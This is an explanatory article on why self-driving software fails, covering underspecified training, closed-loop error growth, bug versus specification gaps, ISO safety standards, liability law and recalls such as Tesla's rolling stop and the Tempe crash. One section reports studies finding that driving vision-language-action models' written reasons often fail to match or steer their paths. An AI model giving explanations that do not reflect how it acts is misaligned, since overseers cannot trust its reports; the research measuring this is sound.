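D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that causes the same fault in every network trained on it. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining that classifier with another seed would probably have reproduced the fault. With an underspecified procedure, a new seed may remove a fault or introduce one, and developers can't tell which from the held-out score. They can look for such faults with stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one required behaviour, such as braking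 for a person away from a crossing, but they can only test behaviours they have thought of.

The paper's experiments covered image recognition, medicine and language, not driving. Evidence from driving models is more limited but consistent with its findings. *PRISM* (2026) reports significant differences between repeated training runs of an end-to-end model, particularly in collision rates, although each published curve is based on only two runs.

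Held-out scores can also overstate how well a model will drive on new streets if it has learned particular ones. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained on the standard data split, in which some training drives pass through test locations, with models trained on a split that keeps the locations separate. The overlap raised DiffusionDrive's average planning score by 6.0 points. The gain was 6.9 points at places with a training drive and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is small enough to be chance. For a second model, LTF, the overall gain ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points depending on the random seeds.

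### End-to-end driving models in 2026

Engineers have been training networks to drive for decades. PilotNet, a system from 2016, converted front-camera images directly into steering commands. Most current end-to-end models produce a path instead, which Guan and colleagues consider easier to inspect because other software can check it for collisions before the car follows it. Many also keep some internal structure, such as an overhead map of the scene. But according to the survey, if a jointly trained model fails, finding the responsible part can be harder than in a modular system.

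A vision-language-action (VLA) model generates text as well as a path. It might produce "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" and then a path that slows the car. Two large developers have published such research:

- Waymo, which operates robotaxis, described EMMA, a model that takes camera images and a route and writes out the planned path as text. Guan and colleagues list only offline tests as evidence for it, and consider text an awkward format for precise control.
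- The chip maker NVIDIA released Alpamayo. One network generates a single sentence that gives a cause for the manoeuvre, and a second network, a diffusion planner, produces the path. The version called Alpamayo-R1 learned from examples only. Alpamayo 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Tesla and Wayve also build driving systems around end-to-end networks, but they keep their production models private, so independent researchers can experiment on Alpamayo but not on the networks in those companies' cars. Results from Alpamayo may not apply to those networks. Models that researchers can download may also run too slowly on a car's computer. On one test vehicle, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set a limit of 1.2 seconds from the newest camera frame to the finished plan, and every plan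 from Alpamayo 1.5 took longer. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 24 metres in 1.2 seconds.

### Whether the stated reasons match the driving

Unlike other networks, a VLA model seems to produce a readable reason for each action. If that text determined the path, an engineer could predict the car's next move by reading it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models. They edited the text a model had generated, left the pictures unchanged and had the model produce a new path. One edit changed an instruction to nudge left around a stopped truck into one to nudge right. Because any rewording might shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

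Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for blanking the cameras. The text had some influence, but much less than the camera images. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, much more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

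A weak link between the model's text and the car's path isn't necessarily bad for safety, because it can keep one wrong sentence from steering the car into a truck. But if the model can override its text, an engineer can't tell from the text where the car will go.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unaltered text with the path. In the scenes where the text specified that the car would go left or right, they noted which side the path ended on.

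| Model | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side | Typical sideways distance between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |

On this measure, the Alpamayo models' own text predicts their direction about as well as a coin toss would. But the measure may understate how well the text matches the driving. A car that nudges left around an obstacle on a road that bends right can end up to the right of where it started, which counts as a contradiction. The bend of the road matters less in full turns, and the distance of 7 metres suggests that AutoVLA's scenes included many of them.

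AutoVLA's text and path could both follow from the driving instruction the model receives, so its high score doesn't show that the text controls the path either. A shared source would explain why the two usually agree even though changing the meaning of the text has little effect on the path.

Training can improve a model's driving without improving the reasons it gives. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether each text fitted the scene. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually arrived at its action. They trained a separate network to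 detect contradictions between the scene, the text and the path, and used it to reward consistency. But they acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could compute its path in some other way and generate text that happens to fit.

The model's written explanation does carry some information about its path. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving clips after applying eight kinds of sensor disturbance to them. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A severe disturbance may have changed both. A sudden change in the explanation could still be a useful warning that the path has become unreliable, even if an engineer can't work out the path from the text.

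### Small differences in a closed loop

A car on the road drives in a closed loop, where every action changes what its sensors record next. A network may learn from skilled drivers, who nearly always stay in the middle of the lane. If it then steers slightly too far to the right, the next picture shows the lane from an unfamiliar position. Its next command may be worse, taking the car further from anything in the training data. Guan and colleagues give this as one reason a model can match recorded drives well and still fail when it controls a car.

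A driving model's planned path can also be faulty even when its start and end points are good. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) presents a method that keeps the endpoint and repairs the rest of the path so that a car could physically follow it. The method needs no retraining and won a closed-loop driving competition.

Whether a small difference grows depends on the whole loop. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures the rate of growth, and *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025) applies it to cars following each other. If two runs start δ₀ apart, they are about δ₀ × *e*^(λ*t*) apart after *t* seconds. A difference of 1 centimetre becomes 1 metre in about nine seconds if λ is 0.5 per second, but shrinks to a tenth of a millimetre in the same time if λ is -0.5.

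*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of a controller trained to imitate an expert can grow exponentially, even if the expert and the physical system are both deterministic and stable. The proof constructs particular problems where this happens, but other systems tolerate errors better. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a simulation in which a small vehicle's neural network received camera images up to 300 milliseconds late. The vehicle's driving became gradually less accurate, but it never left the route. The physical version drives at only 0.15 metres per second, so it moves 4.5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, whereas a car at 20 metres per second would move 6 metres.

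Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, measured such growth on a real road. They drove eight cars in a single lane at 50 mph. The first was a modified test vehicle that could follow speed commands precisely. The seven behind it were identical cars using adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance feature that keeps a set gap to the car in front.

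The first car slowed by 6 mph. Each follower then braked more than the car ahead, until the last had slowed by 25 mph. That took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the human driver in charge. On average, each car made the slowdown about 23% larger.

Analysis could have predicted this growth. From earlier tests with one car following another, Gunter and colleagues fitted a simple rule for the follower:

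acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap - desired gap) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead - own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the car's speed multiplied by a time *T*. The fitted rule also includes a sensor delay, which makes the growth worse. Without the delay, a follower reduces every slowdown only if *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* is at least 2. For this car at its closest following setting, *k*₁ was 0.052, *k*₂ was 0.338 and *T* was 0.819 seconds, which gives about 0.59. In a simulation using the full rule, the last car slowed by about 21 mph, a little less than the real car did.

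All seven car models the researchers tested had this fault, at both the shortest and the longest following setting. A driver following a single vehicle in one of them might have noticed nothing wrong. The cars dated from 2018 and had no full driving system, and Gunter and colleagues caution that human drivers might amplify disturbances even more. But an ADS also has to follow other cars, so its makers have to analyse the line of traffic as well as the individual vehicle.

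Other people's decisions add more thresholds, where a small difference in the car's behaviour can make the rest of the drive very different. A waiting pedestrian may step out if the car slows slightly as it nears the kerb, and may stay where she is if it doesn't.

Simulated driving is sensitive to small changes too. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping network drove the same road in three simulators, failing in two and succeeding in the third. Collisions make repeated runs especially hard to compare. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, stayed within the acceptable variation only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first vehicle collision.

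### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes argue that mathematics makes software unpredictable in principle, and they usually cite the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

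Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to what programs compute. No general method can determine, for every program, whether its outputs have a given property that some programs have and others lack, such as "never commands acceleration towards a pedestrian". For example, a program could first run another program and command acceleration towards a pedestrian only if that one finishes. A method that could always tell whether the combined program is safe could also tell whether the other program finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

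Neither theorem prevents engineers from proving properties of a particular controller. Suppose a car drives at a constant speed *v* of up to 20 metres per second and checks the gap to a stationary obstacle every 0.1 seconds. Once the gap is at most *v*²/12 + 2 metres, the car brakes fully, slowing by 6 metres per second each second. If the gap was larger than this at the previous check, the car has moved at most 2 metres since then. The gap is therefore still more than the stopping distance, *v*²/12, and the car stops in time. This proof covers every speed up to the limit and every obstacle that is far enough away at the first check.

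The theorems also allow programs to use unlimited memory, which no car has. A deterministic machine with finite memory and no new inputs must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, one can always find out which by running the machine and recording its states. In practice, there are too many states, and this was already true of the Manchester computer that Turing used. Driving software is usually simpler than this worst case, because each planning cycle is meant to finish within a fixed time and a neural network typically performs a fixed number of calculations per picture. For some networks, researchers can prove limits on the output for a whole range of pictures at once.

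A proof about the controller still depends on assumptions about the world outside it, a limit unrelated to the halting problem. The braking proof assumes that the obstacle stays still and that the brakes always deliver the stated deceleration. If a pedestrian walks towards the car, the proof no longer applies.

### Identical cars, identical errors

Repeatable software can also cause trouble by responding the same way every time. On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other.

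According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and improperly, leaving it at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car behind the pickup hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Waymo attributed both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

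Different drivers make different mistakes. If one human driver in a thousand misjudged a strange sight like this, and their errors were independent, the chance of two in a row misjudging it would be one in a million. When two cars run the same software, a collision by the first makes a collision by the second much more likely if the situation is similar enough. Both collisions would have been hard to predict before the first one, but after it, someone who knew that the tow truck was still moving and that other Waymo cars were nearby had good reason to expect another.

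The same uniformity lets a company correct a whole fleet with one fix. Waymo developed and tested a fix, began installing it on 20 December 2023 and had updated all its cars by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall in February, covering about 444 vehicles according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*.

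## How a bug differs from behaviour that was intended

Before a company can correct a fault across its fleet, it has to find out what went wrong, and a coding error is only one possibility. When a car drives badly, four things may differ: what its makers wanted, what the specification requires, what the code or trained network computes, and what the car does on the road. A bug is a mismatch between the specification and the code or network that implements it. Other mismatches are other kinds of failure, and sometimes all four match but people outside the company still object to how the car drives.

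### Five failures at a stop sign

Suppose the makers want their car to stop at stop signs and pull away safely. Their specification requires it to stop before the line, then go once its sensors detect no approaching traffic. Speed readings are slightly noisy, so the specification lets the software count the car as stopped below 0.1 metres per second.

Suppose a programmer types 1.0 instead of 0.1, so that at an empty junction the car rolls over the line at nearly 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). This is an implementation fault, a bug in the strict sense, because the code departs from the specification.

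With the number corrected, the car comes to another junction, where a parked van hides the crossing road. It stops at the line, its sensors detect nothing, and it pulls out in front of a cyclist. The cause is a specification gap. The code did what the specification requires, but the makers, who wanted the car to pull out safely, forgot to require it to creep forward until it could see the crossing road.

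At a third junction, snow covers half the sign. The network gives the sign a score of 0.4, below the software's threshold of 0.5 for acting, so the car drives through. The processor is working and the code is as the programmers wrote it. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, in this case in the network, which is a learned component.

The makers might also decide that a full stop at an empty junction wastes time and annoys the drivers behind. They write into the specification that the car may roll through at 2 metres per second if nobody is near, and the programmers implement this correctly. A police officer may well call this wrong, but the programmers have nothing to correct until the makers change the specification.

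A particle could strike a self-driving car's memory and flip the bit that records a stop sign ahead. The car would then drive past the sign, although its code would have stopped it if the bit had been correct. This is a random hardware fault, so an identical car behind it would probably stop.

Whether a failure counts as a bug depends partly on how engineers worded the specification. If it requires the car to stop at every sign that an attentive driver could recognise, missing the snowy sign may violate it, and someone could reasonably call the miss a bug. If the specification requires only that the network find 99% of the signs in a test set, it allows the same miss. A company could therefore reduce its number of bugs by weakening its specification, without changing how any car drives.

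One failure can also have several causes. If the car's map showed the snow-covered sign, the specification could have required the car to stop for signs on the map even when the cameras missed them. The failure would then result from both an insufficient network and a gap in the specification.

### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish a fault from the errors and failures it can cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

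In the first stop-sign case, the mistyped 1.0 is the fault. It is dormant on a motorway, where there are no stop signs. At a junction it becomes active, and the software records that the car has stopped while it is still moving at 0.9 metres per second. This false record is the error. If the junction is empty, the error leads to a failure, in which the car rolls over the line. If a lorry is crossing, the car keeps braking to let it pass and stops completely, so the error does no harm. Engineers who tested the car only with crossing traffic would never see the failure.

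The chain can repeat from one component to the next. If the mistake is in a small program that tells the planner whether the car has stopped, the wrong report is a failure of that program and a fault for the planner.

Avizienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it, and elusive if they can't. The mistyped number is a solid fault. They think most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because activating them takes a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. Autoware's occasional mix-up of gear and velocity messages is an example of an elusive fault. Repeatable execution makes such faults easier to reproduce.

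By these definitions, a system can fail even while it meets its written specification, because correct service means fulfilling the system's function, which is what people intend it to do. The collision by the parked van is a failure caused by a fault in the specification. Avizienis and colleagues acknowledge that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and that whether it counts as a failure can be "subjective and disputable".

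Their definition of a fault also covers bad decisions that developers make on purpose without realising at the time that they are faults. These decisions usually come from trade-offs, for example to preserve performance or save money. The rolling stop could become such a fault if the makers later accept that it was dangerous.

The common argument is of little use to an engineer if it relies on this wide meaning. A defender could then claim that every surprise comes from some human fault, whether in the code, the specification or a decision. Even the flipped bit might count, since somebody chose the memory and its shielding. But the original argument implied that a careful enough check of the code would prevent surprises, and no check of the code would have found the parked van.

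### Checking the car and checking the specification

Engineers call these two kinds of check verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system has stated properties, which normally come from its specification. Validation, as Avizienis and colleagues use the word, examines the specification itself.

To verify the stop-sign software, engineers might send the car to an empty junction and measure its speed at the line. Software with the mistyped number fails this test. The car at the parked van passes every test derived from the specification, because it stopped in the right place and left when its sensors were clear. To find the problem, somebody has to ask whether stopping at the line and looking is enough at a junction like that one.

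A specification can also demand too much. Avizienis and colleagues give the example of a planned American air traffic control system, which was originally allowed no more than 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. Requiring a self-driving car to stop for anything that might be a stop sign would also be too strict, because the car would brake for red shop signs and drivers behind might hit it.

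### How the safety standards divide the hazards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for hazards caused by a malfunction and hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns failures of a car's electrical and electronic systems, including software. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). BSI, the British standards body, says ISO 21448 deals with hazards from a system's performance limits or from its intended function. So the mistyped number and the flipped bit belong mainly under ISO 26262, and the van and the snowy sign under ISO 21448.

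Under ISO 26262, engineers define the "item" they are studying, such as the brakes, and analyse what could happen if it malfunctioned. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could control it. The worst combinations require the strictest development process. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation from a British vehicle-engineering company, points out that the item is harder to define when one central computer runs many of the car's functions. It also criticises "tick box" mentalities towards a standard that specifies what engineers must do but not necessarily how.

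The second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018, is still in force. Its part on software, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), passed a review in 2024, but ISO has marked the part on the concept phase for revision. HORIBA MIRA expected a third edition in the last quarter of 2027 but warned that the date could change.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These may lie in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour, or in the specification or performance of its electronic parts. The standard sorts driving scenarios into a grid, which the stop sign can illustrate:

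| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight, which the car handles well in tests | Low sun behind the sign, which engineers know can blind the camera |
| Unknown | A sign with an unusual sticker, which nobody has tested but the network would recognise | A sign reflected in a shop window, for which the car would brake suddenly in traffic |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the camera, changing the specification or keeping the car off the road when the sun is low. They have to discover an unknown hazard before they can do this, so ISO 21448 has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The German company Validas adds in its introduction to the standard that once an unknown scenario becomes known, the cars have to be updated to handle it. The grid therefore describes what the developers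 know as well as how the car behaves. If a tester finds the shop window, the scenario moves from unknown to known even though the car hasn't changed.

The newest of the three documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI components, so it includes both the kinds of problem covered by ISO 26262 and those covered by ISO 21448. In the stop-sign network, an output insufficiency could be a low score for a snowy sign, a systematic error could be a programming mistake in the software that runs the network, and a random hardware error could be a flipped bit in one of its weights.

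The document deals mainly with machine learning, but ISO notes that it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Its first edition appeared in December 2024, and ISO had marked it for revision by February 2026. ISO 21448 is also under review.

The deliberate rolling stop is harder to classify. If it creates an unreasonable risk, an assessor could treat it as an insufficient specification under ISO 21448. But if people object only because it is illegal or inconsiderate, these standards are little help in deciding whether it is a bug.

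### What developers call bugs

For *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Garcia, Feng and colleagues searched the public records of code changes and discussions in two open-source projects, Apollo and Autoware. They looked in records up to July 2019 for accepted changes labelled with words such as "fix", "bug" or "error". Two researchers read each one and classified its cause, its symptoms and the part of the system it affected. The total was 499 bugs, with some counted more than once because they fitted several categories.

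| Cause | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 74 | 65 | 139 |
| Incorrect configuration | 34 | 102 | 136 |
| Incorrect documentation | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| Wrong value assigned to a variable | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Incorrect condition | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Numerical mistake | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Missing condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Misuse of memory | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistake in coordinating parallel tasks | 2 | 4 | 6 |
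| Other | 19 | 9 | 28 |

Many of these bugs could not have affected how a car drove. The 49 documentation bugs were mistakes in manuals and comments, and another 81 bugs stopped developers from building or installing the software. Garcia and colleagues found that 140 bugs, or 28%, directly affected driving. Their most common symptoms were wrong speeds (42), wrong trajectories (30) and trouble keeping or changing lanes (25). Only five reports explicitly mentioned safety or security, though the researchers think many of the driving bugs were probably dangerous.

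Planning had 135 bugs, more than any other component, followed by perception with 83 and localisation with 57. It also accounted for 90 of the 140 bugs that affected driving. Planning's count may be higher partly because developers can fix hand-written planning rules by editing code. They may correct a network's mistakes by retraining it, and a search for code changes can easily miss retraining.

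Only six of the reported bugs involved coordinating parallel tasks, which seems surprisingly few given how often researchers found messages missing or out of order. Garcia and colleagues infer that such bugs are probably rare, but developers can report only what they notice, and a fault that disappears on the next run is easy to dismiss.

A larger study of the same two projects, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,331 fixes made up to November 2023, 993 of them in Autoware. It attributed nearly 900 to flawed algorithms. That is a much larger share than in the earlier study, but it doesn't show that algorithms got worse, because the mix of projects was different and Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file. Their restriction probably also left out many of the biggest repairs, since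 Garcia and colleagues found that correcting an algorithm took 104 lines of code on average.

Path planning again stood out, with 22.9% of the repairs that Chen and colleagues classified. Corrections to the way data passes through the program made up another 13.6%. In one example they print, the software kept some signals from its own perception and others from an external source. It was supposed to erase the perception data if it became too old, but it erased the external data instead. Replacing one variable name with another fixed this. This is as clearly an implementation fault as the mistyped number at the stop sign.

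Other repairs are harder to classify. Developers changed an existing condition 123 times and added a new one 147 times, often to handle a special case. They also adjusted how the car avoids obstacles (98 times), stops or parks (88) and controls its speed (76). If nobody had specified what the car should do in the special case, the developers were filling a gap in the specification, even though the change is recorded as a bug fix. Neither study sorts its bugs by whether the code broke a written requirement, so we can't tell from them what proportion were bugs in the strict sense.

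Sometimes the fault lies outside the driving software. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that looks for bad driving by altering simulated traffic and weather. In one run, a car driven by Autoware left its path and went into a building. Autoware had kept issuing steering commands, but the simulator, CARLA, had failed to apply them properly. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) present a method for tracing accidents to wrong settings, and they tried it on 12 categories of accident. If the stop-sign threshold were in a settings file, a programmer could read every line of code and find nothing wrong.

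### Whether a trained network can have bugs

Nobody writes a specification that states whether each possible picture contains a stop sign. If engineers could write one, they would hardly need a neural network. So when a network misses a snow-covered stop sign, it is unclear what it has departed from.

Some developers call such mistakes bugs anyway. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The study has a category for "model bugs" in the neural network. One argument for this usage is that people write instructions for the process that produces a network, and can fail to follow them. For example, workers labelling the training pictures might skip snow-covered signs that their instructions require them to mark, or a program might mirror pictures to obtain more examples but leave the label "left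 turn" on a picture that now shows a right turn. An engineer can find either mistake, correct it and train the network again.

Treating the training examples as the specification would define bugs only for the pictures in the training set. A network that got one of those pictures wrong would have a bug, but the pictures that matter on the road are new ones. The model that failed to brake for a pedestrian away from a crossing had not departed from its examples, because they didn't settle what it should do in that case.

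The opposing view is that "bug" no longer applies, because the requirements on a network are usually statistical. Suppose a company requires its network to find the stop sign in at least 99.9% of 20,000 test pictures, so it may miss 20. If it misses 15, it passes, and none of those misses breaks the requirement. If it misses 30, it fails, but nobody can say which 10 of the 30 are the bugs, and there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

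ISO/PAS 8800 fits this view, because it separates output insufficiencies from systematic errors. But a company that drops the word "bug" altogether and regards misses as an unavoidable percentage might not look at where they occur. Suppose all 15 missed pictures come from one junction, where the sign stands in front of a red wall. The network has passed its test, yet every car in the fleet may run that sign every day. A car that does so has still violated its specification, which requires it to stop at stop signs, whatever people call the network's part in the failure.

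To judge a result, a tester needs to know the right answer. Avizienis and colleagues note that for development faults the reference is generally the specification, but for a network that recognises signs, testers typically use labels that people have put on the pictures. If a worker overlooked the snowy sign, the test will count a network's correct detection of it as an error.

It seems most useful to keep "bug" for cases where the data, the training program or the surrounding code violated a written requirement. The unlabelled snowy signs are then a bug if the labelling instructions covered them. If the instructions never mentioned snow, the training process has a specification gap. If the workers labelled everything correctly and the network still misses some signs, that is a functional insufficiency. The distinction works only if developers write down what they require of their data, which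 also gives an assessor something to check.

### Where product liability law draws the line

When someone is hurt, courts may have to decide what kind of failure occurred. American product liability law commonly distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings, though the details vary by state. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

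A memory chip that left the factory damaged fits the description of a manufacturing defect, while the rolling stop and the missing rule about parked vans fit that of a design defect. The mistyped number is harder to classify because it departs from what the makers specified, like a manufacturing defect, but is in every car, like a design defect. The difference can matter to an injured person, who may need expert evidence of a better design to prove a design defect but not a manufacturing defect.

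The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and uses a single test for all defects. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can also be liable if its own later software update introduces a defect.

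Under this test, the makers of the rolling stop could not defend themselves just by showing that the car did what they intended. A cyclist whom the car hit beside the parked van would have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She would not have to show whether the mistake was in the code, the specification or the network.

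## What recalls and crashes show about the line between bug and design

US law can require a safety recall even when the software has no coding error. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that don't meet a federal safety standard or have a safety-related defect. The Act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. Because this definition includes design, a car can have a safety defect while doing exactly what its makers intended.

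The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, investigates how a system is designed to behave as well as whether it malfunctioned. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation that it expected to cover the system's "intended behavior" in school zones.

In a software recall, the company usually updates the cars over the air instead of bringing them back to a workshop, and it may finish the update before it announces the recall. In late 2025 Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix for cars that were passing stopped school buses and, if so, whether it would file a recall for it.

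To file a recall, the manufacturer sends NHTSA a Part 573 report, a form with boxes for the defect, the risk, the cause and the remedy. These reports are often the most detailed public account of what driving software did wrong, but the manufacturer writes them and sometimes leaves the cause blank.

### A rolling stop that worked as designed

In October 2020 Tesla released a version of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software that could roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach. FSD Beta was a driver-assistance feature and not an ADS, because a human driver had to supervise it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

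1. The driver had enabled the feature.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car went through at up to 5.6 mph without stopping; otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

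Tesla must have written that list deliberately. The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* reports that the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles also came with a notice that the car might perform rolling stops. The code therefore did what Tesla intended, but the intended behavior was illegal in most US states, which require a full stop.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). He had some reason to say so, because a car travelling at 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about half a metre. But conditions 4 and 5 cover only what the car detects. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the junction as empty and the car would roll into it.

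Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, then decided to recall 53,822 cars. Although it knew of no crashes or injuries, Tesla told owners in a letter headed *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL* that the cars had a safety defect. The remedy was to disable the feature.

### A broken link between two chips

Three months earlier, Tesla had recalled cars with the same FSD Beta software because of an unintended fault. Tesla explained in its October 2021 filing for recall 21V-846 that an update could break communication between two chips in the car's computer when the car woke from certain standby modes. Neural networks on one chip then ran less regularly than they should have and could report wrong velocities for nearby vehicles. The car might sound a collision warning or brake hard for no reason. The recall covered about 11,700 cars, and Tesla sent out a corrected version within days.

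This is an implementation fault, because no plausible specification would have the chips lose contact after a standby period, and Tesla's repair restored the behaviour it had intended. The fault also shows that irregular timing, which researchers measured in Apollo only as missing messages, can affect the brakes of a real car.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving system, with a safety operator behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs what the software did.

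| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
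| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever Uber's software gave her a new label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The software needs at least two readings to calculate a pedestrian's speed and direction. For example, if a pedestrian crosses a road at 1.4 metres per second, two readings taken a tenth of a second apart will be 14 centimetres apart. Each new label left the software with only one usable reading, so it had to start again.

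The software then fell back on the object's label, predicting that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. A correct label might not have helped, because the NTSB found that the system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber's developers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or find another path, or the operator could take over. They had also decided that if full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound a warning and slow gradually instead of braking fully.

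The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at 6 metres per second squared, it would have reached the same spot at a little over 20 mph. This rough calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force. The car would also have arrived later, and she might have walked clear by then.

Several kinds of failure combined here. The changing labels were a functional insufficiency in perception, the missing allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks was a specification gap, and the delay and gradual slowing were deliberate. The loss of an object's position history is harder to classify. If Uber's engineers had required the software to keep that history after relabelling an object, discarding it was a bug. The NTSB described the discarding as the way the system worked, which fits a design decision whose consequences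 nobody had worked out. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep the history.

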